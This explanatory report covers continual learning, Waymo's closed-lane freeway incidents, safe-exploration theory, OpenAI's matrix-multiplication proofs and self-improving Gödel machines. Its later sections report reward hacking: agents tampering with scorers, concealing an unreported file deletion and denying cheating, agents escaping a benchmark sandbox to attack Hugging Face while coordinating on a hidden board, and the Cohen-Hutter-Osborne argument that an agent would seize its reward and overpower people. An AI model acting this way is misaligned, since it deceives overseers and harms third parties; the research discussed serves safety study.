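Some researchers think that an agent with limited capacity has to keep learning, however well its developer trained it. Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton call the underlying idea the big world hypothesis: the world is always bigger than the agent, so the agent can't store a complete solution and should keep adjusting an approximate one.

Suppose an agent has room to store only one number, its prediction of how many drinks it will sell tomorrow. Customers buy 10 a day in the colder half of the year and 30 a day in the warmer half. The best fixed prediction is wrong by 10 drinks a day on average. If the agent replaces the number each evening with that day's sales, it is wrong only on the two days a year when the season changes, and its average error falls to about 0.1. An agent with room for both numbers and the dates when the season changes could stop learning. The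 big world argument is that the real world always contains more such patterns than any agent can store.

Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) formalise this idea mathematically in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*. In their model, the agent is part of its environment. One example of such an environment is Conway's Game of Life, a grid in which each cell's next state depends on its eight neighbours. The grid can carry out any computation, so a region of it can act as an agent. They proved that the region's size limits what the agent can remember and compute. Adding capacity never removes the limit, because the environment is always larger. AIXI avoids the limit only because it has unbounded computing power and is not part of its environment.

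Lewandowski and colleagues define a goal called interactivity, which is high when an agent's future behaviour is complex but the agent can predict it from its past. Under this goal, any agent that stops learning does worse than it could. They also built a test that measures how much lower prediction errors are for an agent that keeps learning than for one that has stopped. Ordinary deep networks struggled to sustain this advantage. Deep linear networks, which can represent only much simpler relationships, did better, and their results improved with size.

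The mathematics strongly supports the claim that every real agent has limits, but its support for the claim that every agent must keep learning is weaker. Interactivity rewards an agent for finding new things to learn, while an agent running a shop is rewarded for profit. If customers' habits are simple and stable, an agent that has worked them out could stop learning without losing anything. The argument also doesn't require changes to the weights. In the example with one stored number, the agent could keep that number in a notebook instead.

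### Long context and frequent retraining

The opposing view is that deployed models can keep fixed weights, as long as they have long contexts and good records, and their developers replace them often. The Vending-Bench scores give this view considerable support. Replacing Grok 4.3 with Grok 4.7 raised the final balance by more than $10,000, and no agent had to learn between simulated years.

Even a context window of a million tokens would hold only 1% to 2% of the output from a run of Vending-Bench 2, so the agent would still have to choose what to keep. Preserving its reasoning between moves helped GPT-6 Astra greatly in ARC-AGI-3, but those games were much shorter than a year of running a shop.

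New versions are not always better at a particular job. Opus 5.5 finished with $1,947 less than Opus 5, although the difference is within the $2,094 margin that Andon Labs gives for Opus 5. A new version also starts with no information about a shop's suppliers and customers, so it depends on the records its predecessor left.

For a vending machine, frequent retraining and good records may well be enough, because most of what the agent needs to remember is easy to write down. Skills that are hard to put into words are harder to teach. Anthropic suspects that many of Claudius's problems arose because its training to be helpful led it to make decisions like a friend who wants to be nice. A written rule against unwise discounts does not teach an agent to recognise a dishonest customer. People often learn this by being cheated a few times, but Claudius, with fixed weights, would have to wait for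 a new model.

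## Waymo's driverless cars: acting where mistakes cannot be undone

Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs almost 4,500 driverless taxis in American cities. By Waymo's own analysis, they had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same 271 million miles. But in November 2026 California barred them from its freeways because they kept driving into lanes closed for construction.

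A car cannot try out a closed lane the way a player of ARC-AGI-3 can try an unknown key and restart the level if it was a mistake. Waymo replaces most of this exploration with human examples, simulation and remote staff, which work well in common situations but much less well in rare ones.

### How the cars drive and learn

Each car carries cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), lidar captures the exact shape of the surroundings, cameras read signs and traffic lights, and radar tracks speeds and works in heavy rain, fog and dust. The car also has a detailed map, which Waymo describes as a prior. Since the map already shows the road's permanent features, the car can use its computing power for whatever is new, such as a detour.

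Waymo's software predicts what other road users will do and proposes a path. It uses a few large neural networks, which replaced many small modules, such as one for detecting pedestrians and another for traffic lights. A separate safety system checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws, and can block it.

Recordings of human driving are a natural source of training data, but imitating them is not enough. In 2022 Yiren Lu and colleagues at Waymo trained a driving policy on more than 100,000 miles of city driving. Adding reinforcement learning in simulation cut collisions and other safety failures by over 38% in the most difficult situations. The simulated traffic has to react to the car, but vehicles in a replayed recording repeat the same movements whatever the car does.

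Waymo also built an automated critic that looks for unsafe, illegal or uncomfortable driving, both on the road and in simulation. Engineers then concentrate on the hardest cases it finds.

Remote staff help with situations the car cannot interpret. Waymo explained in a 2024 post about this service that the car can send a person a question, such as which lane a confusing set of cones leaves open, but remains in control and makes the final decision. The car must detect that it needs help before it sends a question, and it would not do so if it had mistaken a closed lane for an open one.

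### The safety record

Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) quotes the company's estimate that its cars were in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been. If that is an 82% reduction, human drivers would have had about 1,025 such crashes over the same distance (3.8 per million miles), and Waymo's cars had about 185 (0.7 per million miles).

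Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, most of them at Waymo, described the method in a 2025 study of the first 56.7 million miles. They count every crash in which someone reported an injury, no matter who caused it. They calculate the human rate from police records and mileage estimates for the same cities and road types, giving more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most. They also raise the human rate to allow for injury crashes that nobody reports to the police.

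That last adjustment is an estimate, and it favours Waymo, but an independent study also found a large difference. According to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, the study's rates were 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people, over about 50 million miles.

There is much less evidence on deaths. The United States has roughly one road death per 80 million miles driven, so 271 million miles of average driving would lead to only three or four. Even a record of no deaths over that distance could not show precisely how much safer the cars are.

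### Driving into closed lanes

Waymo had trouble with construction zones well before the ban. Holt's (2026) *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* reports that the company stopped freeway driving in May after several cars entered closed sections, and began to restart it in late July. In between, it issued a recall, which for a software fault usually means an update. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes cars that had driven past signs marking a closed ramp.

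The problem returned in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) lists eight incidents in closed lanes between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9. Another car drove onto the shoulder to try to pass police who were deliberately slowing traffic.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles restricted Waymo's permit on November 11, calling the company's freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide. It had offered them in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

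On November 19 Waymo filed two recalls, each covering all 4,488 cars. One concerns police officers directing traffic by hand, and Waymo had already finished the update for it. The other concerns closed freeway lanes, and at the end of November Waymo's only remedy was to keep the cars off freeways. California's restriction will stay until Waymo corrects the problem, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*.

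The ban and the safety record are compatible. Waymo drives about 50 million miles a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). At that rate, 11 incidents in 40 days is about one per two million miles. None caused a collision or an injury, so they did not affect the crash rate.

The incidents could still have been dangerous. If each had a 20% chance of ending in a collision, all 11 would pass without one about 9% of the time. The people at risk are construction workers on foot, so the regulator had good reason not to wait for more data.

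An earlier repair also seems to have failed. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that federal investigators are examining a software update from late 2025 that was meant to stop the cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. Most of the violations took place after Waymo said it had installed the update.

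### Why rare events dominate the remaining work

A fleet meets common situations so often that engineers soon have plenty of examples. The remaining situations are each rare, but there are very many of them. A good overall record can hide poor driving in these situations, just as a neural network's good average accuracy can hide bad predictions on a rare task.

Suppose an event happens once in ten million miles. Someone who drives 13,000 miles a year would meet it about once in 770 years. Waymo's fleet would meet it about five times a quarter. If engineers want 100 examples, half for training and half for testing, the fleet has to drive a billion miles, which takes five years at the present rate.

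Checking a repair on the road is slow too. Suppose engineers install an update and the cars handle the next five encounters correctly. Five encounters take about three months to occur, and a car that still failed 45% of the time would have a 5% chance of handling them all correctly. By then, the engineers will probably have changed the software again.

Rare events are common when taken together. If there are 1,000 kinds, each occurring once in ten million miles, the fleet encounters a rare event every 10,000 miles, or about 5,000 a quarter, but it seldom encounters the same kind twice in a short time. Some kinds will not have appeared yet. An event that happens once in a billion miles has a 76% chance of not happening in the first 271 million.

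Simulation helps most after a car has first encountered a situation. Engineers can then recreate the scene and vary the position of the cones, the weather and the traffic thousands of times. Waymo reports tens of billions of simulated miles, far more than its cars could drive. But simulated miles are only as useful as the simulator is realistic, and a planner trained in it may learn to exploit its errors. Engineers also cannot deliberately simulate a situation that nobody has thought of.

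### Exploring where mistakes are permanent

Even an agent with unlimited computing power would struggle to learn to drive by experiment. A dogmatic prior can stop AIXI from exploring, and a much more reasonable prior can do the same if a mistake would be permanent.

Suppose an agent will drive to work for 1,000 days. It earns 1 point a day on a familiar road and would earn 1.1 on a new road if that road is safe. The agent's prior gives a 20% chance that the new road leads to a crash on the first day, after which there are no more rewards. The familiar road is worth 1,000 points, and the new one is worth 0.8 × 1,100, or 880. AIXI therefore stays on the familiar road every day, even if the new one is safe. As with the dogmatic prior, a longer life would not change its choice.

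A designer could force the agent to keep exploring, but this can destroy it. In *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020), Michael Cohen, Elliot Catt and Marcus Hutter studied agents that are certain to approach the best possible performance in every computable environment. They proved that unless the true environment lets such an agent get close to perfect rewards, it will eventually be either destroyed or incapacitated, meaning that it can no longer even get itself destroyed.

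An untried action might always lead to something better. For any event the agent could cause, such as driving off a cliff, some computable environment matches everything the agent has seen so far but gives the maximum reward forever after that event. An agent that must also do well in that environment has to keep trying to cause the event, and in the real environment this behaviour takes it over the cliff.

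Exploring less and less often does not avoid the problem. Suppose each experiment has a 10% chance of being fatal, and the agent experiments on day t with probability 1/t. It makes only about 14 experiments in the first million days, but the number grows without limit. Its chance of survival is about 24% after a million days and 6% after a trillion, and keeps falling towards zero.

If the probability of experimenting falls faster, as 1/t², the agent runs an average of only 1.6 experiments in its lifetime. It has an 84% chance of surviving forever, but it will probably never try most actions. The theorem does not cover AIXI, because AIXI does not guarantee good long-run performance in every environment.

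Cohen, Catt and Hutter warn that learning methods that assume an ergodic environment, where the agent can recover from any mistake, may be entirely unsuitable for dangerous environments.

### What a mentor changes

A mentor who already knows which actions are safe can provide the missing information. If the agent in the example sees its mentor drive the new road once without trouble, and one trip is enough to show that the road is safe, the agent can switch roads and earn 1,100 points.

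Cohen, Catt and Hutter designed an agent called Mentee that explores only in this way. It sometimes hands control to the mentor and watches what happens. It does this more often when it expects to learn a lot, so the handovers become rarer as its uncertainty shrinks. They proved that Mentee eventually performs at least as well as the mentor. In a small simulated world with permanent dangers and a weak mentor, Mentee outperformed both the mentor and agents designed to explore everything.

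The guarantee is weaker than optimality, because Mentee may never learn that the new road is better if the mentor never takes it. The guarantee also depends on the mentor avoiding traps, because Mentee cannot undo the mentor's mistakes either.

Cohen and Hutter added a second safeguard in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020). Their agent collects its most probable hypotheses until their combined probability reaches a chosen level. It then judges each action by the worst result any of them predicts.

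Suppose a car sees a row of cones beside its lane and has three hypotheses:

- The lane is open (70%), and continuing is worth 10 points.
- The lane is open but slow (25%), and continuing is worth 8 points.
- The lane is closed and workers are ahead (5%), and continuing costs 100 points.

The average value of continuing is 4 points. If stopping to ask is worth 0, an agent that maximises the average drives on. A pessimistic agent with its level at 90% does the same, because the first two hypotheses together already have a weight of 95%. With its level at 99%, it must also consider the third hypothesis, so it asks the mentor.

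Cohen and Hutter proved that a sufficiently pessimistic agent is very unlikely ever to cause a kind of event that has not happened before, given an assumption about the agent's hypotheses. The agent also asks its mentor for help less and less often, and eventually does at least as well as the mentor. The main attraction for driving is that nobody has to list the dangerous events in advance.

Like AIXI, these pessimistic agents need too much computation to build, and pessimism also has practical drawbacks. A car that stops for every improbable danger would obstruct traffic, and stopping on a freeway can itself be dangerous. At 65 miles an hour, a car travels 290 metres while it waits ten seconds for remote staff to answer.

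### LeCun's argument about learning speed

Yann LeCun, a neural network pioneer who left Meta to found AMI Labs, argues that present methods are missing something basic. In a talk in Paris in July 2026, he said that large language models handle symbols well, but that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*).

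IT之家's *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026) reports remarks Yann LeCun made in Seoul in October. Any teenager can learn to drive with a few hours of practice, he said, but nobody has built a car that can drive itself everywhere, or a robot that can do a task without training for it. He wants AI systems to learn world models, which predict the consequences of actions.

Waymo's safety record does not refute this, because it measures how well the finished system drives and not how quickly it learned. California requires teenagers to practise for 50 hours with an adult. At 30 miles an hour, that is 1,500 miles, and Waymo's fleet has driven 180,000 times as far. (Waymo did not need all that distance to reach its present standard, so the ratio overstates the difference.)

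The teenager also has 16 years of experience of moving objects and other people. LeCun has often estimated that a four-year-old, awake for about 16,000 hours and receiving two megabytes a second through the eyes, has taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes, similar to the amount of text used to train a large language model. He argues that people can reuse this experience when they learn to drive.

A few hours of practice do not produce a safe driver. American drivers aged 16 to 19 have almost three times as many fatal crashes per mile as older drivers. Teenagers also learn with a mentor in the next seat, who can stop them before a mistake does permanent harm.

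General-purpose AI models can now apply some of what they know to driving a real car. In Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler's *DrivingBench*, language models controlled the steering, accelerator and brakes of a Toyota Corolla on a course marked with cones. Each model had up to three attempts in one continuous conversation, so it could learn from its mistakes while its weights stayed fixed. GPT-6 Astra completed 49% of the course on its first attempt and all of it on the second. Claude Fable 5.1 completed 9%, 10% and 45% on its three attempts.

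This is fast learning, but on a very easy task. Astra took more than five minutes to cover 135 metres, slower than walking pace, and a person kept a foot over the brake. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Scientists Download Frontier AI Model Into Self-Driving Car Let It Loose* that most attempts ended before the car got past the first corner, generally because the model misidentified which side of a line of cones the lane was on.

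Robots have made progress too. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed π0.5, a robot model that could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes where it had not been trained. After training in about 100 homes, it did roughly as well in a new home as a version that had trained there. The model generalised from one home to another, although the tasks were familiar. Wang Xingxing, founder of the Chinese robot maker Unitree, still considers weak generalisation the biggest obstacle for robots, as 文汇报's *李飞飞、杨立昆纷纷入局，AI“下一个必争之地”会诞生人类智能吗？* (2026) reported in August.

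LeCun is therefore right that machines still learn most physical skills far more slowly than people do. His stronger claim, that language models are the wrong route, has less support. Astra improved at driving between two attempts, and Waymo now uses models that combine vision and language to interpret scenes such as a police officer's hand signals at a crash. A much more direct comparison with a teenager would be to give such a model 50 hours with an instructor and then an ordinary driving test.

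## Faster matrix multiplication: optimising where answers can be checked

In October and November 2026, OpenAI published AI-generated proofs that settle how fast a computer can multiply large matrices, which are tables of numbers. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about n^2.25 arithmetic operations, and no method can do better. The best earlier method took about n^2.37.

A wrong proof, unlike a driving mistake, harms nobody, and a computer can reject it. This automatic check also supplies the reward, which is given in AIXI's definition but which a builder has to produce. In most other work, the builder can reward only a stand-in for the real aim, such as passing a set of tests, and AI agents sometimes cheat to pass. On Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of AI safety tests, agents cheated in 0.8% to 62.8% of runs, depending on the model.

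### How much faster the new method is

The standard method multiplies two n-by-n matrices with n³ multiplications, so a pair of two-by-two matrices takes eight. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. He had set out to prove that eight was the minimum, according to Quanta Magazine's *Mathematicians Inch Closer to Matrix Multiplication Goal* (2021).

Strassen's method also works on larger matrices, because one can cut each matrix into four blocks and treat the blocks as numbers. Multiplying two 1,024-by-1,024 matrices this way involves ten rounds of cutting and takes 7¹⁰ multiplications, or about 280 million, while the standard method takes 8¹⁰, or about 1.07 billion. For n-by-n matrices, the number of operations grows as n^2.81. The smallest power that any method can approach is called the exponent of matrix multiplication.

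The table shows the number of steps for n = 10,000, ignoring constant factors.

| Method | Exponent | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3 | 10¹² |
| Strassen, 1969 | 2.81 | 1.7 × 10¹¹ |
| Best before OpenAI's results | 2.371 | 3 × 10⁹ |
| OpenAI, 2026 | 2.25 | 10⁹ |

The threefold gain in the last row is theoretical. Pass (2026) gives another proof of the new upper bound in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* and describes the constant factors as "enormous", so the method has no practical use.

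### From AlphaEvolve to 9/4

AlphaEvolve, an earlier AI system that Google DeepMind announced in 2025, had made a small advance on the same problem. It uses a language model to propose changes to a program, runs and scores each new version, and builds on the best ones. It found a way to multiply four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where two rounds of Strassen's method take 49. Applying this method to larger matrices, divided into blocks, gives an exponent of 2.79, which was far above the record. Genewein and colleagues also credit AlphaEvolve with improving circuits in production chips.

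One can easily check such a method by replacing the numbers with letters, expanding the formulas and comparing all 16 entries of the answer with the definition of matrix multiplication. A member of the Lean community did this for AlphaEvolve's method with ordinary algebra software, which took a few seconds.

OpenAI's faster method starts from the multiplication of polynomials. In Pass's version, the aim is to multiply one polynomial A by several others, P₁, P₂ and so on, using fewer multiplications than there are products. Three multiplications can give four products:

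$$A(P_1-zP_2)+zA(P_2-zP_3)+z^2A(P_3-zP_4)=AP_1-z^3AP_4$$

The middle terms cancel. If the polynomials are short enough, the two remaining products do not overlap, so one can read off both and find the others by subtraction. This alone saves nothing, because each polynomial in brackets is slightly longer than the originals. But in a longer chain, a gap opens between the two remaining products, and part of another product fits into it. A chain of c multiplications then gives c + 2 results.

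Repeating the trick with more variables multiplies the saving. For each c, Pass's construction can reach any exponent above:

$$\frac{3}{2}\cdot\frac{\log\left(1+\frac{3}{c-1}\right)}{\log\left(1+\frac{2}{c}\right)}$$

With c = 10 this is 2.367, already slightly below the old record. With c = 100 it is 2.261, and it approaches 9/4, or 2.25, as c grows.

The other half of the result is a lower bound, which nobody can test by running a program because it concerns every possible algorithm. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, outlines the 111-page proof that OpenAI released on November 24. If some algorithm had an exponent below 9/4, one could use it to repeatedly shrink a kind of network that tests whether all the words in a list are different, until the network was smaller than another theorem allows. The paper also proves a lower bound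 for each matrix size. For n = 10,000, every method needs at least 500 million multiplications or divisions, even if additions aren't counted.

Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that he had never expected any lower bound above 2 to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP.

OpenAI also wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean version leaves out division, which the paper allows. Strassen showed in 1973 that leaving out division does not change the exponent for infinite number systems, such as the real numbers.

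### What the model did and what people did

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* describes the October release, which included the faster method. An internal model produced the results, and the average result took about as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, and the results fell into 372 groups. So most of the problems probably remained unsolved.

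OpenAI was more specific about ten results it had published in August. According to its account, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the model found the arguments, people used it to turn them into manuscripts, and it then formalised them. Finding all ten solutions would have cost a customer roughly $2,000.

People have also built on the matrix result since its release. OpenAI's October proof showed that fast algorithms exist but did not construct one. Pass constructed one, and so did Shpilka (2026) in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. Alimzhan Amanov, Maxim van den Berg and Jeroen Zuiddam extended the upper bound to every number system in which division works.

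### Search and training with a checker

A checker makes it possible to search by trial and error. If a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it has a 99.3% chance of solving it at least once in 5,000 attempts, and the checker can identify the correct answer. Levin search also relies on a quick test, but a trained model can concentrate on answers that look promising.

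The checker has to be very reliable. Suppose one candidate answer in 1,000 is correct. If the checker accepts every correct answer but also accepts one wrong answer in 1,000, about half of the answers it accepts will be wrong.

Developers also use checkers to train models. In a common form of reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to the same problem, and the checker gives each a reward of 1 if it passes or 0 if it fails. If two of 16 answers pass, the average reward is 0.125. Each passing answer beats that average by 0.875, and training makes it more likely in proportion to this margin. Training also makes each failing answer slightly less likely. If all 16 fail, the model learns nothing, so developers need problems that it can already solve occasionally.

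Mathematics and code suit this method because checking an answer is usually much easier than finding one, and a model can fail millions of times without doing harm. As in AlphaZero's self-play, nobody has to judge each attempt. Checking also saves human effort afterwards. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* explains that someone confirming the August results needs to read only 12 formal statements instead of 249 pages of proof.

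A person still has to read those statements, because Lean cannot check whether a statement means what its author intended. If a statement required an algorithm to be correct only for all-zero matrices, Lean would accept a proof that a useless algorithm meets that requirement.

Software tests are a weaker check than a formal proof because they cover only the cases someone wrote down. For example, a program can pass three tests of a sorting function by storing the three expected answers.

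### How far the skill carries over

There is less evidence about work that no computer can check. In 2025 Maggie Huan and colleagues trained a model with 14 billion weights on mathematics alone. With reinforcement learning, the model also performed well in other areas, while training it to imitate written solutions often damaged its general abilities. This is encouraging, but the model was small by current standards, and such tests mostly have answers that are easy to mark.

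OpenAI's papers suggest that quality can be much lower where nothing checks it. One of the October papers proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems. Dana Moshkovitz, a computer scientist who had worked on the conjecture for years, read the paper on the night of its release. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, quotes her calling it "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help". She also found many of its citations irrelevant and confusing. The proof has a Lean certificate, but Lean does not check explanations or citations.

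This was one expert's first reaction to one paper. Moshkovitz also found that Astra could answer a question about the proof by combining claims from different parts of it. OpenAI has promised better citations and explanations in future releases.

The model also makes mistakes in proofs that Lean has not checked. Maier reports that OpenAI withdrew three such papers in October after someone found a sign error. Three out of 722 is a small number, but mistakes in long, badly explained proofs are hard to find, so there may be more.

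### Cheating when the score is a stand-in

Reward hacking is getting a high score without doing the intended task. Gray Swan, an AI security company, tested 20 models for it. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in which an agent could tamper with the scorer, reach its goal in a way that defeated the purpose, or do something it had no permission to do. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

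| Model | Share of runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The exact rates are uncertain (the range for Opus 5.5, for example, is 1.2% to 7.8%), but the difference between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance. Some of the most capable models cheat least, so more capable models do not necessarily cheat more. But a low rate in a test may not hold elsewhere, because models sometimes recognise tests, as Fable 5.2 did in Vending-Bench.

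Other tests have found much more cheating. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models tested by the UK's AI Security Institute cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) examined 22 models on 23 such tasks. The models passed 41.5% of the time but solved the task honestly only 26.1% of the time, so the ordinary score greatly overstated their ability. Telling them not to cheat and warning them of the consequences cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%.

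Training can teach a model to cheat because a checker rewards every answer that passes. Suppose a model solves a task honestly in 20% of attempts and passes by cheating in 5%. One in five rewarded attempts is a cheat. If the model solved a harder task honestly in only 1% of attempts and still passed by cheating in 5%, five in six rewarded attempts would be cheats. Training would then mainly reinforce cheating, so harder tasks need better checkers.

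Cheating also carries over to new tasks. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that could see their teammates' work. When Vaid told agents that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated before seeing anyone else cheat. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Of the agents that had previously seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem with no earlier work to copy, compared with 32% of those that had not seen one. Rejecting a cheat did not stop it from spreading, as 34% of agents cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat.

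These experiments did not change the models' weights, but training can have a similar effect. Faisal cites an August Anthropic study in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark called ExploitGym escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They were looking for the benchmark's answers, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, discussing ways to deceive the automatic scorer.

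### Would an ideal agent seize its reward?

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued in 2022 that a sufficiently advanced reward maximiser would probably try to control its own reward. In their main example, a box displays a number from 0 to 1 that shows how well the world is going. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as its reward.

Two hypotheses fit everything the agent has seen. The reward may depend on the number the box displays or on the number the camera reads. The agent can find out which by holding a card with a "1" on it in front of the camera.

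Suppose the agent receives a reward of 0.6 per step by improving the world, has 1,000 steps left and gives the camera hypothesis a probability of 10%. Trying the card loses the agent at most one step's reward, 0.6. If the camera hypothesis is true, the card raises the reward to 1 for each remaining step, a total gain of about 400. The expected gain is therefore about 40, so the agent tries the card for the same reason that AIXI pressed the unfamiliar button.

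The agent would then want to make sure that nobody removed the card. It could always make its reward slightly safer by using more energy and other resources, which people also need. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne conclude that the result would probably be catastrophic. Their argument assumes that:

- the agent can form hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person can;
- it plans rationally and understands the value of experiments;
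- it has no strong initial bias towards the hypothesis its builders intended;
- testing the hypotheses costs little;
- taking control of the reward is possible, and an advanced enough agent could overcome people who tried to stop it.

The third assumption matters less if the agent plans far ahead. Suppose the camera hypothesis needs 20 more bits than the intended one, so its probability is about one in a million. The experiment is still worthwhile if the agent has at least about 1.6 million steps left, which is 18 days at one step per second.

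The fourth assumption is easier to challenge. If people were watching and would switch the agent off for covering the camera, the agent could lose all its future reward by trying the experiment. Limiting how far ahead the agent plans would also help, since an agent that counts only today's rewards gains nothing from a takeover that brings reward next year. Another option is Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, which asks a mentor before trying anything that might go badly wrong. Under each of these safeguards, the agent gives up some of the reward that an unrestricted agent could earn.

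Alex Turner made a different objection in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*. Training strengthens behaviour that earned reward, but this need not produce a network that pursues reward as a goal. A network that earned reward by writing good proofs may just be disposed to write good proofs. The objection is strong for trained networks, but it does not apply to AIXI, which maximises reward by definition. The ExploitGym agents also show that trained models sometimes pursue a score at the expense of the task, although this is far from planning to control their reward permanently.

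### Giving AIXI a different goal

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, the December 2025 paper that replaced AIXI's reward with a utility function, cites the argument of Cohen, Hutter and Osborne as one reason for the change. If an agent would seek power whatever rewards it was given, its creators may want to specify its goal directly.

One earlier example is Laurent Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent, which tries to learn as much as possible about its environment. In 2011 Mark Ring and Orseau argued that if agents could alter their own observations, a reward maximiser would give itself perfect rewards, but a knowledge-seeking agent would leave its observations alone because it learns nothing from data it has made up. However, such an agent has no reason to do anything else that people want.

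A utility function for a useful task is harder to protect. In the December 2025 paper, the function depends on the agent's history of actions and observations, not directly on the state of the world. An agent whose goal is to see a tidy room could tidy the room or put a photograph of a tidy room in front of its camera.

Some of AIXI's programs stop producing output, so the builder also has to choose a value for every history that ends early. A careless choice could make the agent try to cause such an ending.

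## The Gödel machine and its descendants: programs that improve themselves

A Gödel machine is a program that can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that searches for improvements, once it has proved that the rewrite will raise its expected reward. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed it in 2003 and named it after the logician Kurt Gödel. Unlike AIXItl, which also relies on proofs but has a fixed proof checker, a Gödel machine can replace its proof checker with a faster one.

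Nobody has built a full Gödel machine, because useful proofs about real programs are too hard to produce. The Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025 tests changes to its own code instead of proving that they help, and it raised its score on a set of programming tasks from 20% to 50%. AI companies run a similar process on a much larger scale when they use their models to help develop the next ones, although people still supervise the work.

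### The parts of a Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, builds the machine from four parts:

- a problem solver, which chooses actions in the environment and can use any method, even AIXItl;
- a utility function, usually the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life;
- a set of axioms describing the hardware, the machine's own starting code, the costs of computing and acting, and whatever its builder knows about the environment;
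- a proof searcher, which looks for replacement programs and for proofs that they are better.

The proof searcher runs programs that write proofs, dividing its time among them as Levin search does. These programs can add only axioms and statements that follow from earlier lines, so they cannot write an invalid proof. They can also read the machine's memory and add its contents as facts, which allows proofs to use observations. This also saves work when running a program is the quickest way to find out what it does.

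The machine switches to a replacement program only after proving a statement of this form:

$$u\big(s\oplus(\text{switch}=1),\,Env\big)\;>\;u\big(s\oplus(\text{switch}=0),\,Env\big)$$

Here s is the machine's internal state at a chosen moment in the near future, Env is the state of the environment, and u is the utility from then on. The left side is the value of switching at that moment, and the right side is the value of keeping the current program.

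A Gödel machine can prove that a rewrite is worthwhile without knowing exactly how much total reward it would get either way. Suppose a subroutine will use a billion steps over the rest of the machine's lifetime, and a rewrite that takes a million steps would make it twice as fast. The rewrite saves a net 499 million steps. If the machine can prove that extra steps raise its reward, it can prove that the rewrite is worthwhile.

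Schmidhuber also considers much larger changes. A machine that will run for 100 years might spend the first ten building faster hardware. Even if it received no reward in those years, its total reward would be higher if the new hardware raised its yearly reward by more than about 11%. The machine may even change its utility function, but only if the change is an improvement as measured by the old one.

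### In what sense the machine is optimal

Schmidhuber's optimality theorem shows that, in one sense, a Gödel machine does not miss a better improvement by accepting the first one it finds. If the machine does not switch programs, it goes on searching, so the value of not switching already includes every better replacement it might find later. A proof that switching is better therefore shows that switching now is better than continuing to search.

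The theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, and it measures value by the given utility function. If the axioms describe the world incorrectly, a rewrite with a valid proof can still do harm. The theorem also doesn't guarantee improvement, since a machine that never finds a proof, and so never changes, still satisfies it.

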